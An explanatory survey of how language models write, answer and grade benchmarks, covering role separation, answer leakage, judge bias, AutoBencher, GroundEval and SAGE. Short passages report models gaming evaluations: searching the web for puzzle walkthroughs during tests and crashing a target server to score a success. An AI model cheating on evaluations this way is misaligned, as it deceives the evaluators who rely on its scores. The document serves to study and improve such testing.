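# Separate models for writing, answering and grading tests of language models

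## The three roles and what each may see

A benchmark is a set of questions or tasks that developers, researchers and governments use to measure language models. For years, people wrote the questions and the correct answers, and a short program compared each model's answer with the stored one. Language models now do much of this work. One model writes the test, another answers it and another grades the answers, though sometimes a single model or company does all three jobs. This saves a lot of labour, but if the models share an error or a preference, a score can rise without any gain in ability, and this can't be detected from the score alone. Some researchers therefore give the jobs to different models and control what information each one receives.

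Older tests are fixed lists of questions with stored answers, such as MMLU, which has exam-style questions in 57 subjects, and GPQA, which has 448 science questions written by specialists. Fixed lists become less useful as their questions turn up in training data, and stored answers work poorly for marking free-form writing. To address the marking problem, *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) used GPT-4 to grade replies to 80 open-ended questions. Soon after, models began writing questions too. *Auto-Arena* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) automated the whole sequence, with one model setting questions, pairs of models debating them and a committee of models picking the winner. By October 2026, *AutoSciBench* (2026) was using one model, either Claude Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.6 Sol, for every stage of writing a scientific benchmark, and the same two models to assess the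 benchmark's quality.

### Terms

An item is one test question together with what a grader needs to mark it. *BenchBench* (Zheng, Luo and colleagues, 2026) represents an item as a triple of question, reference answer, and metadata such as format and declared difficulty. The reference answer is the answer key. Where many different wordings could be right, as with an essay or a research plan, the key is replaced by a rubric, which lists the criteria a grader uses to score the answer.

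The generator is the model that writes items, the solver is the model under test, and the judge is a model that grades the solver's answer. A verifier, which can be a model or an ordinary program, checks each item before it enters the test. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from NAAIMES, a measurement network of nine countries and the European Union, defines items, rubrics and model judges in much the same way, except that its rubrics are meant to be developed with help from domain experts. It has no term for the generator because it covers only existing tests.

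Published names for these roles vary. *CoEval* (Apartsin and Aperstein, 2026) has a teacher, students and judges. Zheng and colleagues have designers and answerers, and Zhao and colleagues have an examiner, candidates and a committee. "Student" can mislead, since elsewhere it usually means a model trained on another model's output. "Judge" is more misleading, because it can also cover the verifier's role. In *A2RBench* (2026), a system that generates abstract puzzles, the judge vets the puzzle's rule, reviews the code and the finished puzzle, and later marks the solver's answer. If it misses a misreading during vetting, the same model still marks the answer.

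A model family is a group of models from one developer that share training data, methods or ancestry. *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three ways the models in two roles can be related: they can be the same model, one can descend from the other (through further training or by training on its outputs), or they can belong to the same family. One company's model can descend from another's, so a judge from a different company is decent evidence of independence but doesn't guarantee it.

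### Who may see what

A strict division of labour gives each role only what its job requires:

| Role | Source material | Question | Answer key | Solver's answer | Solver's identity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generator | Yes | Writes it | Only if nothing else can supply it | No | No |
| Verifier | Yes | Yes | Yes, after trying the question without it | Trial runs only | No |
| Solver | Only in an open-book test | Yes | No | Its own | Its own |
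| Judge | Only if marking requires it | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

The judge gets the answer key because judges grade poorly without one. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* reported that models failed to grade maths and reasoning questions when they did not know the answers. *RAVEL* (2026), a study of model-written text, removed parts of a judge's set-up one at a time and found that removing a good reference answer lowered the judge's performance most. Without it, the judge agreed with human raters about which of two pieces was better only 56% of the time on the end-to-end writing task, slightly above chance.

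Working systems don't always follow these rules strictly, sometimes on purpose. AutoBencher, which searches for hard questions, gives its generator source material that the solver never gets. *ToolGate* (2026), which builds scientific questions that call for simulation software, sends its generator the outcomes of earlier attempts. This feedback helps the generator write usable questions, but it could also lead the generator to tailor them to what one particular solver gets right or wrong.

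The restrictions in the table guard against five leaks:

- key into question wording
- key into solver
- generator into solver, through shared habits
- generator into judge
- solver into judge

A generator that knows the answer can easily give it away, say by making the correct option the longest or by quoting a phrase that occurs only in the right document. Flynt (2026), in *GroundEval*, withholds the answer from the model that phrases the question. *ToolGate* tests for the leak afterwards: a model without tools sees only the question and the options, answers three times, and the system throws the item out if at least two answers are right. The screen also removes questions that the model can answer from general knowledge. (It costs some good items too. With four options and independent blind guesses, a perfectly clean question would fail about 16% of the time.)

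The solver most often gets the answer key through training data, which is contamination, but it can sometimes also find the key during the test. In *Cheating on AI Agent Evaluations* (2025), Hamin and Edelman, of the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, call any such access solution contamination. In their logs, models searched the web for walkthroughs of security puzzles and looked up newer versions of the code they had to repair. Successful cases were rare, making up at least 0.3% of logs on the security puzzles and at least 0.1% on the coding test. Using a fresh workspace for each run helps, as does keeping the test data secret. In July 2026 the US standards agency NIST launched a programme to evaluate models on blind test data, which they cannot have seen beforehand, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*.

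A test can favor a solver from the generator's own model family even if no text passes between the two models. They have facts, gaps and phrasing in common, so the generator may write questions that cover what the solver happens to have learned, in wording that suits it. Zheng and colleagues measure this as a family gap, which is a solver's average score on tests written by its own provider's models minus its average score on tests written by other providers' models.

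The generator's habits can also affect the judge's scores. Li and colleagues trained small models on text from GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash or Llama 3.3, then had those three large models judge the trainees' answers. For each pair of judges, they calculated the percentage by which a judge's win rate for its own trainee exceeded the two judges' mean win rate for that trainee. If a trainee's own judge gave it a win rate of 60% and the other judge gave it 40%, the score would be 20%. The bias was large for GPT-4o and Gemini, which averaged 23.6% with one kind of trainee and 27.9% with another, but close to absent for GPT-4o and Llama, which averaged −0.1% and 1.7%. The generators in these experiments wrote training data, but a reference answer or rubric in the generator's style could cause the same bias in a test.

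Finally, the solver can influence the judge in two ways. The first is self-preference, a judge's tendency to score its own answers, or those of models in its family, above their quality. Hiding the solver's name doesn't fully prevent this, because style and format remain visible, so Zhao and colleagues bar judges that belong to the same family as a model they are judging. *WorldBench* (2026), where models write code for 3D block worlds, uses Google's Gemini or Gemma models in all six judge roles, and one of the five models under test is Gemini 3.1 Pro. The developers disclose the overlap but ran no judge from another family to measure its effect. The second is what Hamin and Edelman call grader gaming, in which an answer exploits a hole in the scoring. On an internal security benchmark, at least 4.8% of logs contained a success that came from crashing the target server instead of exploiting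 the intended flaw.

### A worked example

Suppose model A has ten facts wrong, and a test of 100 questions covers each of them once. A writes the questions and the key, answers the questions, and grades the answers. Its ten errors appear in both the key and its answers, so it scores 100 when it should score 90. Model B takes the same test and gets every question right. Ten of its correct answers contradict the key, so B scores 90 instead of 100 and ranks below A.

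Whether a new judge changes anything depends on what it does when the key conflicts with its own knowledge. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, tested this by replacing correct reference answers with wrong ones and asking 13 models to grade by the wrong key. Their condition with plausible wrong answers is the closest match to an honest false belief. In that condition, GPT-5 graded science questions as the key required 98.1% of the time, and GPT-4o did so 77.1% of the time. Lee and colleagues count following the key as the good result, and it is when the key is correct. In A's test, a judge that follows the key more closely carries more of A's errors into the final score.

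GPT-4o's lapses would only partly fix the problem. Across the judges in the study, accuracy fell most on answers that matched the wrong key, which the judges often rejected despite the match. Such a rejection lowers A's score but doesn't raise B's.

| Source of the key | Judge | A's score (truth: 90) | B's score (truth: 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | 100 | 90 |
| A | New model that follows the key | 100 | 90 |
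| A | New model that rejects every answer on the ten faulty items | 90 | 90 |
| A | New model that knows the ten facts and ignores the key | 90 | 100 |
| Correct outside source | Any model that follows the key | 90 | 100 |
| Correct outside source | A, ignoring the key where it disagrees | 100 | 90 |

A judge that ignores a wrong key because it knows the right answers will produce the right scores. But its beliefs then serve as the key, so its false beliefs will distort the scores on other questions. A correct key from outside fixes the scores even if A still does the grading, provided that A follows the key. If A overrules it, the scores are the same as in the original case. A program removes that risk when answers are short enough to match mechanically. Zheng and colleagues use programs wherever they can, leaving about 22% of responses to a model judge.

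An answer key doesn't correct bias in the choice of questions, though. A still decides what to ask about, and if it keeps to topics it knows, the test will favor A even though both scores are accurate. Zhao and colleagues criticize earlier work on these grounds for telling the question writer to ask only what it was confident of answering. They don't give their own examiner that instruction or tell it that it will compete.

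### Where else a key can come from

The simplest outside source is a document. *Grounding Generative Evaluations of Language Models in Unsupervised Document Corpora* (Majurski and Matuszek, 2026) generates questions from collections of text and applies the method to three recent documents, two of them newer than the models' knowledge cutoff. A solver cannot have memorised a document that did not exist when its training ended. The generator can still misread the passage, but someone else can look the passage up and catch the mistake, which they couldn't do if the question relied only on a belief inside A.

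Program execution is a stricter check. *EnigmaForge* (2026) hides logic puzzles in bundles of invented records and uses a logic engine to confirm that each puzzle has exactly one solution and that deleting any single clue would allow a second. *ToolGate* requires a solution script with each question and runs it, which catches calculation errors but not a script that correctly computes the wrong quantity. The generator and the tool-using solver both run on GPT-5.5, so they could well make the same mistake in method.

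With simulation, the program builds a situation and derives the answer from it. *MindTopo* (2026), a test of reasoning about topology, samples a state, draws the picture that the solver will see, and derives the key from the state, without human labels. Its planning tasks have no stored answer, so the simulator carries out the solver's moves and checks whether they reached the goal. A simulated test can cover only the kinds of situation that someone has programmed.

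When a question can't be settled by lookup or computation, agreement among solvers can stand in for an answer key. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) has a second model read the first model's answer in a single pass, without generating any text, and uses the second model's output probabilities to flag likely errors. Agreement is the weakest of the three sources for the problem at hand, because if the other models share A's ten false beliefs, they will agree with A on all ten and appear to confirm them.

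The answer key can come from later events. When the generator writes a question about next quarter's inflation figure, the answer doesn't exist yet, so it can't leak. But such a test measures forecasting, and nobody can grade it for months.

### Measuring agreement

NAAIMES advises evaluators to check a model judge against human grades on a representative sample. Because people also disagree with one another, it makes sense to compare the judge's agreement with them to their agreement among themselves. In *InsightPro* (2026), three experts scored 72 model-written research ideas. Their scores correlated at 0.57 with one another and at 0.59 with those of GPT-6 Astra, acting as judge. This is good evidence that Astra can tell better ideas from worse ones about as well as an expert. The result is not evidence against self-preference, though, because the ideas came from systems running on Astra,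 and if Astra raised every score by the same amount, the correlation would not change.

The usual statistic for comparing whole rankings of models is a rank correlation, which runs from 1 (same order) through 0 (no relation) to −1 (reversed). Suppose the true order of four models is 1, 2, 3, 4, and a test swaps the top two. Spearman's coefficient is 1 − 6Σ*d*²/(*n*(*n*² − 1)), where *d* is the difference between a model's two ranks and *n* is the number of models. Here it is 1 − 12/60, or 0.8. Kendall's coefficient counts pairs of models. Five of the six pairs are in the right order and one is reversed, which gives (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67.

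Kendall's figure is usually the lower of the two and the easier to interpret. Apartsin and Aperstein report 0.95 (Spearman) and 0.87 (Kendall) for one ranking of 13 models. If there were no ties, the 0.87 means that about five of the 78 pairs were in the wrong order. Both coefficients depend only on the order of the scores, not their size. A test that gave every model ten points too many would still have a perfect rank correlation with the truth. A and B in the example above have a correlation of −1 because they are in the wrong order.

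Cohen's kappa measures how often two graders give the same verdict, corrected for the agreement expected by chance. It is (observed agreement − chance agreement)/(1 − chance agreement). If two graders each pass 90 of 100 answers, they would be expected to agree on 82 by chance. If they actually agree on 88, kappa is 0.06/0.18, or 0.33.

The same raw agreement can be much stronger evidence that a judge is reliable when passes and fails are closer to even. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a study of legal question answering, a model judge agreed with human raters on 88.3% of answers. Chance would have produced about 55%, so kappa works out to 0.74, compared with 0.88 between the two human raters. Kappa does not show whether a judge is too strict or too lenient, and this one was stricter than the humans. Of all the answers, 10.8% were failed by the judge but passed by the humans, and 0.9% were passed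 by the judge but failed by the humans. As a result, the solver's accuracy was 72.0% by the human marks and 62.1% by the model's.

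## AutoBencher and question writers with privileged sources

A model that writes a test from memory can only write questions about facts it has learned, and other models of similar strength have mostly learned them too. ChatGPT scored above 97% on the questions from LM-Examiner, an earlier system that worked this way. *AutoBencher* (Li, Kaiyom and colleagues, 2025) proposes giving the generator privileged information, which is something the solver lacks, such as a Wikipedia article or a computing tool. The generator can then find the answer in the article, which is much easier than recalling it, while the solver still has to answer from memory.

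### What AutoBencher looks for

AutoBencher treats test-making as an optimization problem. People set the goals, and the system searches for a topic whose questions meet them best. It scores each topic from the accuracies of a group of models, *v*₁ to *v*ₘ:

- Difficulty is 1 − max(*v*), the error rate of the best model.
- Separation is the average distance between a model's accuracy and the group's mean. If three models score 90%, 60% and 30%, separation is (0.3 + 0 + 0.3)/3, or 0.2.
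- Novelty is 1 − *r*. A linear regression predicts the accuracies from the models' results on older benchmarks, and *r* is the rank correlation between predicted and actual accuracies. If the new test ranks the models just as the old ones would suggest, novelty is near 0.
- Importance, which the paper calls salience, is a yes-or-no matter. For factual and multilingual questions, a topic passes if its Wikipedia article has at least 500,000 views. For maths and safety, people decide.

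Among the topics that pass, AutoBencher picks the one with the highest novelty + difficulty + 10 × separation. (Separation values are small, so without the 10 they would hardly count.)

### The search

1. The generator, GPT-4 Turbo, proposes five topics within a domain such as history.
2. AutoBencher drops the unimportant ones.
3. For each remaining topic, the generator receives the privileged information and writes 50 questions with answer keys.
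4. A weaker model (GPT-3.5 Turbo, Mixtral-8x7B or Mistral-7B) answers them without that information.
5. The generator sees the solver's accuracy on each topic and proposes new topics on which accuracy should be lower.
6. After eight rounds, AutoBencher applies the full formula to every topic, using 17 models, and the generator writes 300 to 500 questions on the winner.

The feedback in step 5 includes only accuracy, because measuring novelty and separation requires running all 17 models. The search therefore favors whatever a single solver of modest ability gets wrong.

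The privileged information depends on the domain. For history, economics and science, it is a set of Wikipedia articles, and the generator has to write questions that a solver could answer without the article and whose answers can be checked against it. For maths, the generator writes Python code along with each question, and the code's output is the answer key. For other languages, the generator writes the question in English and a translation system translates it. Safety tests need no privileged information, since the right response to a harmful request is always to refuse.

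### One question from article to score

In the economics run, the generator proposed Fordism, Henry Ford's system of mass production. The article on Fordism had about 500,000 views, so the topic passed. The generator then used the article to write the question "What was a byproduct of Ford substantially increasing his workers' wages?" and the key "Giving them the means to become customers". Each solver saw only the question. GPT-4 Turbo compared the solver's answer with the key, wrote out its reasons and marked the answer right or wrong.

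Gemini Pro ranked sixth of 17 on the economics subjects in MMLU, but its accuracy, or share of right answers, was only 48% on AutoBencher's economics test. OpenChat-3.5, a small open model that ranked eighth on MMLU, got 67%, level with the best. The novelty term rewards surprising results like these.

The Ford question is flawed, though, because the wage rise had other by-products, such as lower staff turnover. A solver that named one of those would be marked wrong under the answer key despite giving a historically correct answer.

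AutoBencher gives the roles different information but not different models. GPT-4 Turbo wrote the questions and answer keys and graded the answers, and a slightly later version was one of the 17 solvers. Li and colleagues saw no sign that this overlap helped OpenAI's models. Claude 3 models often came first, and a run with Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the generator ranked the GPT and Claude models in the same order.

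### How much harder the tests were

The project produced about 4,000 questions in six domains. In each cell of the table, the first number is for existing human-written tests and the second is for AutoBencher.

| Domain | Novelty | Separation | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| History | 0.05 → 0.39 | 0.031 → 0.042 | 0.10 → 0.44 |
| Economics | 0.13 → 0.43 | 0.011 → 0.026 | 0.06 → 0.32 |
| Science | 0.22 → 0.39 | 0.020 → 0.031 | 0.40 → 0.48 |
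| Multilingual | 0.24 → 0.57 | 0.043 → 0.047 | 0.61 → 0.11 |
| Maths | 0.24 → 0.84 | 0.178 → 0.122 | 0.39 → 0.51 |

The headline gains are 27 percentage points in novelty and 22 in difficulty, and Li and colleagues write that the improvements hold in all domains. They don't. Both headline figures match the average of the first three rows only. The multilingual test was far easier than the human-written one, and the maths test separated models less well. Over all five rows, the average gain in difficulty is about 6 points. (In the sixth domain, safety, models complied with 38% of AutoBencher's harmful requests, against 28% for HarmBench, an existing set.)

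The best evidence that privileged information makes questions harder comes from a run in which GPT-4 Turbo wrote economics questions from memory. Difficulty fell from 0.32 to 0.0, and the median model answered 95% correctly. That is a large effect, though in one domain. The search also raised difficulty, which in science was 0.48 with feedback from earlier rounds and 0.14 without it.

What made the questions hard is less clear. It could be the topics, or it could be the way GPT-4 Turbo wrote about them. To find out, Li and colleagues gave paid crowd workers the same topics and access to Wikipedia, and asked for challenging questions. These are the averages for history, economics and science:

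| Test | Novelty | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 0.13 | 0.19 |
| AutoBencher's topics, questions by crowd workers | 0.30 | 0.22 |
| AutoBencher's topics, questions by GPT-4 Turbo | 0.40 | 0.41 |

Li and colleagues conclude that the improvement comes from the topics and not from quirks of GPT-4 Turbo. That is mostly right for novelty, where the topics alone produce about 60% of the gain, but they produce only about 16% of the gain in difficulty. The rest depends on who wrote the questions. GPT-4 Turbo may simply have written harder questions than the crowd workers did, or it may have written more questions like the one about Ford's wages.

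### When the generator misreads its source

An article helps only if the generator reads it correctly, because the generator also writes the answer key. Human checkers found wrong answers in the key for 3.0% of items in maths, 3.3% in economics, 6.7% in science and 7.2% in history. The overall rate of about 5% is at the top of the 1–5% range that Li and colleagues cite for human-made datasets.

The true rate of faulty items could well be higher. For the factual domains, GPT-4 Turbo selected a paragraph of the article, and crowd workers judged whether the key was correct according to that paragraph, or according to the whole article if the paragraph didn't contain the answer. This check catches a key that contradicts the source, but it can easily miss a question with several right answers or a key that answers a slightly different question.

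One sample item that the paper presents as factually correct has the second problem. The question asks what happened to ammonoids, extinct relatives of squid, during the Permian–Triassic extinction. According to the key, they "suffered a selective extinction pulse 10 million years before the main event". That happened, but in an earlier extinction. Nearly all ammonoids died out in the Permian–Triassic extinction, and a solver that gave this answer would contradict the key.

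Code doesn't prevent misunderstandings in maths either. For the topic "probability of two dependent events", the generator wrote a question about the chance of rolling a 1 on a die and then flipping tails. The answer key, 0.08333, is correct, but the two events are independent.

A search for difficulty makes these errors more harmful. If the generator tends to misread the articles on some topic, solvers will do badly there, and the search will count the topic as a success. The separation term gives some protection at the final stage, because a question that every solver gets wrong doesn't separate them. Zheng and colleagues found the same tendency in their own generated tests, with a correlation of −0.62 between invalidity and discrimination.

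### What later generators changed

AutoBencher's results describe models from 2023 and 2024, so the gaps it found in Gemini Pro's knowledge are of little interest now. The method remains more relevant, although several later generators don't use a privileged source.

Yuan, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Powered Benchmark Factory*, have the generator answer its own question several times. If the most common answer conflicts with the key, the model compares the two lines of reasoning and chooses between them. This catches slips but not errors the model makes consistently. The share of repeated answers that disagreed with the key had a correlation of 0.42 with the question's difficulty for other models, while the generator's target difficulty level had a correlation of only 0.02.

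Generated items still need human checks. The programming problems in *AutoCodeBench* (2025) had already passed a model critic, but six annotators judged only 87.6% of those they examined to be valid.

By 2026, strong models could write hard maths problems from prompts alone. In *MathDuels* (Xu, Jin and colleagues, 2026), each of 19 models wrote 30 problems for the other 18 to solve. The writer first drafted instructions for making a hard problem, then wrote the problem, then revised it to be harder. In a trial with the four strongest writers, solvers failed 5% of the time on problems written in a single step and 25% of the time on problems written in all three steps. Letting the writers run code made almost no difference.

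This doesn't refute the AutoBencher result. A maths problem can be hard to reason through even when the generator and the solver have the same factual knowledge, but prompting can't supply a historical date that the generator never learned. Even in MathDuels, 39% of the problems were easy enough for every solver to get right.

MathDuels also assigns the checking to a separate role. When at least one solver misses a problem, a verifier running on GPT-5.4 drops the problem if it has no unique answer. Otherwise, the verifier picks the correct answer from those submitted, and that answer replaces the writer's key. It dropped 11 of 570 problems. GPT-5.4 also competes, so Xu and colleagues repeated the check on 414 problems with Gemini 3.1 Pro. The two verifiers agreed on whether to drop a problem 97.5% of the time.

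### Hard only because the writer has a secret

Privileged information makes a question hard by withholding something from the solver. If too much is withheld, the question no longer tests ability. Suppose a generator writes a test that repeats the question "What number from 1 to 100 am I thinking of?" 50 times, and 17 solvers guess at random. The best solver will probably get two right, so difficulty is 0.96. Chance differences between the solvers' scores add about 0.12, because AutoBencher's formula multiplies separation by 10. The total is 1.08 before novelty is added, which is higher than the 1.01 that AutoBencher's real economics test scores with novelty included.

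So the formula alone would rank the guessing game higher. The other rules exclude it because they require a topic with a popular Wikipedia article, an answer key that the article confirms, and questions that a solver can answer without the article. AutoBencher relies on its instructions to the generator to meet the last requirement.

Li and colleagues suggest looking for tasks where "forward is easier than backward" as another way to give the generator an advantage. Factoring is an extreme example. Multiplying 101 by 103 to get 10,403 is easy, but finding the factors of 10,403 takes some searching. If the two primes have a thousand digits each, a computer can still multiply them almost instantly, but no published method could factor the product in a practical amount of time. The key is correct and anyone can check it, but the question can't be used to compare the solvers because they all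 fail. The writer would fail too if it didn't already have the factors.

Models already write questions of this kind when a contest rewards them for it. *The Token Games* (Henniger and Poesia, 2026) set 18 models to duel with puzzles in the form of short Python programs. A solution is any input that makes the program return "true", and a writer loses the round if its own solution fails, as happened with 28.2% of the puzzles. This rule excludes wrong answer keys, but writers can still base puzzles on secrets. GPT-5.4, the most successful writer, beat Grok 4.20 with six lines of code that concealed a factoring problem. The strongest writers favoured hashes and ciphers, which are designed to be easy to compute and hard to reverse.

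Henniger and Poesia therefore had each model try to solve its own valid puzzles again without its notes. The models solved 90% of them overall, and GPT-5.4 solved 83% of its own. For about 15% of GPT-5.4's valid puzzles, both GPT-5.4 and its opponent failed to find a solution. Henniger and Poesia attribute these failures to genuine difficulty, but a puzzle that depends on a secret would produce the same result.

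Two conditions exclude the bad cases. Someone other than the question writer must be able to confirm the answer key, which rules out the guessing game. A solver without the writer's notes must also be able to reach the answer with the time and tools the test allows, which rules out factoring huge numbers.

The second condition is harder to check. Having the writer solve its own puzzle again is a decent start, but a fresh copy of the same model has the same tendencies and might well pick the same number. Skilled people are a more independent check. *Is your benchmark truly adversarial?* (2024) counts a question as adversarial only if skilled people are more likely than models to answer it correctly, and adjusts the score when experts disagree. That would exclude both the guessing game and the factoring problem. It would also exclude any fair question that is too hard for people, and testing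 the strongest models in maths now requires such questions. For these, the practical check is to have a different model try the question without the notes. If it can reason its way to the answer, the question is solvable. If every model fails, the scores can't show whether the question is extremely hard or depends on a secret.

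## GroundEval, Sage and question writers kept from the answer

In GroundEval, a 2026 system for testing agents (models that search files and use tools on their own), a program works out the answer to each question from a company's records. A language model then phrases the question without seeing the answer. AutoBencher, by contrast, gives the question writer more information than the solver.

Showing the model the answer and telling it not to give hints works badly, at least in longer writing, though it would be simpler than withholding the answer. Holtzman and West (2026), in *Can You Keep a Secret?*, gave seven models a secret word, told them not to mention it or hint at it, and asked for a short story. A second copy of the model then saw two stories written with different secrets and picked the one that went with a given word. Guessing would be right 50% of the time, but Llama 4 was right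 79% of the time and Claude Opus 4.6 78%. The secret word did not appear in any story, so a search for forbidden words would have found nothing.

When a stricter instruction told the models to avoid every theme connected with the word, most wrote stories so unrelated to it that the guesser tended to pick the wrong story. With GPT-5.4, the guesser was right only 8.8% of the time, so reversing its guesses would have given the right answer 91% of the time.

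The effect disappeared in one-line jokes, partly because several models told the same stock joke whatever the secret was. A test question is closer in length to a joke than to a 450-word story, so question writers may well leak less than these figures suggest. But if the writer never has the answer, there is no need to measure how much of it leaks.

### From records to answer key

GroundEval takes four inputs: a log of who did what and when, the documents an agent can search, the access rules for each role, and a configuration file. In the configuration, a person declares which kinds of event cause which others and which kinds of event ought to follow which. From these, the program builds three kinds of question:

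| Kind | Example | How the program finds the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Silence | Was a postmortem written for an escalation? | Looks in the log for a matching postmortem |
| Perspective | Could Morgan have known by 5 March that a customer might leave? | Checks whether the evidence existed by then and whether Morgan's role could read it |
| Counterfactual | Would the postmortem have come sooner if the escalation had ended earlier? | Looks for a declared cause and effect that share an identifier and fall within a time limit |

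(An escalation is a problem that staff pass up to someone more senior, and a postmortem is a written review of what went wrong.)

Flynt tested the system on a simulated company with 72 people, nine systems such as Slack and email, and 22,530 events over 60 days. The company comes from *OrgForge* (Flynt, 2026), a simulator in which ordinary code determines every fact and writes the log, while language models write only the text of messages and documents. If the log contains no postmortem, none was written, whereas at a real company someone may have written one in a private file.

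The simulator can still produce a document that contradicts the answer key. When a model reviews a colleague's code, for example, the simulator takes the verdict from a separate data field, not from the prose. If the model praises the code in the prose but requests changes in the field, the log records a request for changes, and a solver that read the review would get the answer wrong. Flynt reports a score of 0.9962 out of 1 for agreement between prose and log, which suggests such conflicts are rare.

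### One question, step by step

Suppose Morgan opened an escalation on 5 March and, under the configuration, a postmortem with the same escalation number should follow within ten days.

1. The program finds the escalation and searches the log for a postmortem with that number.
2. It finds none, so it sets the label to "does not exist". It also lists the places where an agent must look before giving that answer.
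3. A language model receives the actor (Morgan), the date, the event type and a phrasing style, and writes the question.
4. The program checks the wording against the label and a list of forbidden patterns.
5. The solver searches the records and fills in a structured answer. The program compares this with the label and checks which documents the solver opened.

The check in step 4 rejects four kinds of wording. These invented examples show what each would catch:

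| Reason for rejection | Example |
|---|---|
| Contains the answer | "Is it true that no postmortem exists for Morgan's escalation of 5 March?" |
| Contains a document's identifier | "Does page CONF-118 review Morgan's escalation of 5 March?" |
| Uses a telling phrase | "Which required step did the team skip after Morgan's escalation of 5 March?" |
| Is circular | "If the escalation had not led to a postmortem, would it have led to a postmortem?" |

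A neutral version would be "Did anyone write a postmortem for the escalation that Morgan opened on 5 March?" If the model's attempts keep failing, the program uses a fixed template instead. (One of Flynt's own sample questions asks about "escalation ESC-42", which would fail the second check if escalation numbers count as document identifiers.)

When a question's wording depends only on the actor, date, event type and style, a solver can't learn more about the label from the wording than from those four things. But they can still reveal a lot. If Morgan's team never writes postmortems, for example, a solver could learn to answer "no" whenever it sees Morgan's name. GroundEval therefore caps the number of questions per actor and per event type, and balances Silence questions between events that happened and events that didn't. The answer is "yes" for half of the Perspective questions, "no"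 for a quarter because the person's role lacked access, and "no" for the other quarter because the document didn't exist yet.

The wording check uses the label, so it could still reveal a little about it. If questions with one label failed the check more often, the fixed template would appear more often with that label, and a solver could learn to use the template as a hint. Counting the templates under each label would show whether this happens.

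### What a solver can guess without the records

A closed-book check is a good test of these precautions. Flynt gave DeepSeek-V4-Pro the 96 questions twice, once with search tools and once with no documents at all. These are its average answer scores, out of 1:

| Kind | Questions | No documents | Search tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perspective | 30 | 0.200 | 0.214 |
| Counterfactual | 27 | 0.220 | 0.063 |
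| Silence | 39 | 0.487 | 0.359 |

On two of the three kinds of question, the model did better without the documents. Flynt thinks it exploited regularities in the phrasing of the Perspective and Counterfactual questions. For the Counterfactual questions, the model more likely benefited from how the program selects them. The program builds them from causes and effects it has already found in the log, and Flynt doesn't describe balancing the "yes" and "no" answers. "Yes, the outcome would have changed" is therefore probably the usual right answer, and checking the wording of the questions can't fix that.

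Closed-book checks find leaks in other generated tests too. In *Generating Leakage-Free Benchmarks for Robust RAG Evaluation* (2026), a model without access to the accompanying text correctly answered 19–39% of questions generated directly and 1–14% of those generated by the paper's own method.

### An answer with scores of 0.90, 0.85 and 0.000

One Silence question asked whether anyone had created a certain page in the company's document store on 2 March and, if not, what step the team had missed. The page existed, but DeepSeek never opened it and answered, in fluent prose, that there was no such page. GroundEval scored the answer 0.000 and the search 0.273. Silence questions weight the answer 30% and the search 70%, so the total was 0.191. Flynt then showed the question and DeepSeek's written answer to two model judges, Kimi-K2.6 and ChatGPT-5.5, which scored the answer 0.90 and 0.85 respectively.

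This shows that fluent prose can mislead a judge that has nothing to check it against. Because neither judge had the answer key or the record of searches, the result doesn't show that a program grades better than a judge with the same information. A judge told that the page existed would only have had to compare "yes" with "no".

The question could also have been more neutral, because "If not, what step was missed" suggests that something is missing. A writer without the label can't use such a phrase to reveal the answer, but the phrase can still push a solver towards "no", which is what DeepSeek answered.

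One Perspective question was whether Patty, who worked in human resources, could have known by 24 February about a design discussion between Jax and Morgan. DeepSeek answered yes, because Patty had attended a meeting with both of them. The answer in the key is no, because Patty's role can't read meeting transcripts. In ordinary English, though, people can know about a discussion without permission to read the transcript. The writer received neither the label nor the rule behind it, so it couldn't make the question fit the rule. If it were given the rule but not the label, it could write a more precise question, such as whether Patty's role had access to the record.

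DeepSeek opened forbidden transcripts during that search, and Flynt counts seven violations. GroundEval should penalize this by multiplying the total score by (1 − *v*)², where *v* is the violation rate. That penalty seems to be missing from the published total of 0.230, which is the search score of 0.384 multiplied by its 60% weight, plus 0 for the answer.

### What the program can't grade

GroundEval can grade only what can be checked against the records. Flynt excludes style, persuasion, creativity and subjective quality, so an essay or a sales pitch would need a different kind of grader.

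People also have to write and review the configuration. The software flags some mistakes, such as a causal rule that matches no events or a reference to a missing document, but it can't check whether a declared cause is real. In Flynt's Counterfactual example, staff opened an incident about a fault in a data system, and there was contact with GitHub about code-ownership rules on the same day. DeepSeek treated the topics as unrelated and denied any causal link. According to the answer key, the incident led to the contact, and the incident ticket does refer to a Slack thread connecting them. Someone who knows the company has to judge whether that amounts to causation. If the rule is wrong, the program will consistently mark good answers wrong.

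### When the writer can work out the answer

GroundEval's question writer can't work out the answer because it never sees the records. Withholding the answer key isn't enough for a maths problem, because a model that can read the problem may be able to solve it. In *SAGE*, Hirtz, Jafarrahmani and colleagues (2026) measured how often a model inserts its own answer when translating problems into Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs.

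One of their examples is to find *n* such that 4ⁿ = 64². A faithful translation states that exactly one such *n* exists and leaves the solver to find it. A translation that leaks the answer states that if 4ⁿ = 64², then *n* = 6. Lean accepts both as well-formed statements, and would also accept the second with *n* = 7, because the proof comes later.

The experiment gave the model, Qwen3.6-27B, 300 competition problems from the Omni-MATH collection without answers or solutions. In the simplest set-up, the model did the whole translation in one call. Another added an instruction not to calculate or insert an answer. Sage, the full system, divides the work into four calls to the same model. The first restates the question as a claim without solving it, the second separates the assumptions from the goal, the third writes the Lean code and the fourth tidies the file. Sage then adds rounds of correction.

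| Set-up | Contains an answer | Faithful | Faithful, with no answer inserted |
|---|---|---|---|
| One call | 71.7% | 40.0% | 11.3% |
| One call, told not to solve | 61.0% | 34.7% | 14.3% |
| Separate stages | 1.0% | 29.7% | 29.7% |
| Separate stages with correction | 2.7% | 50.3% | 48.7% |

The first two leak rates are percentages of all 300 drafts. Counting only the translated questions that Lean accepted barely changes them, to 72.6% and 63.0%.

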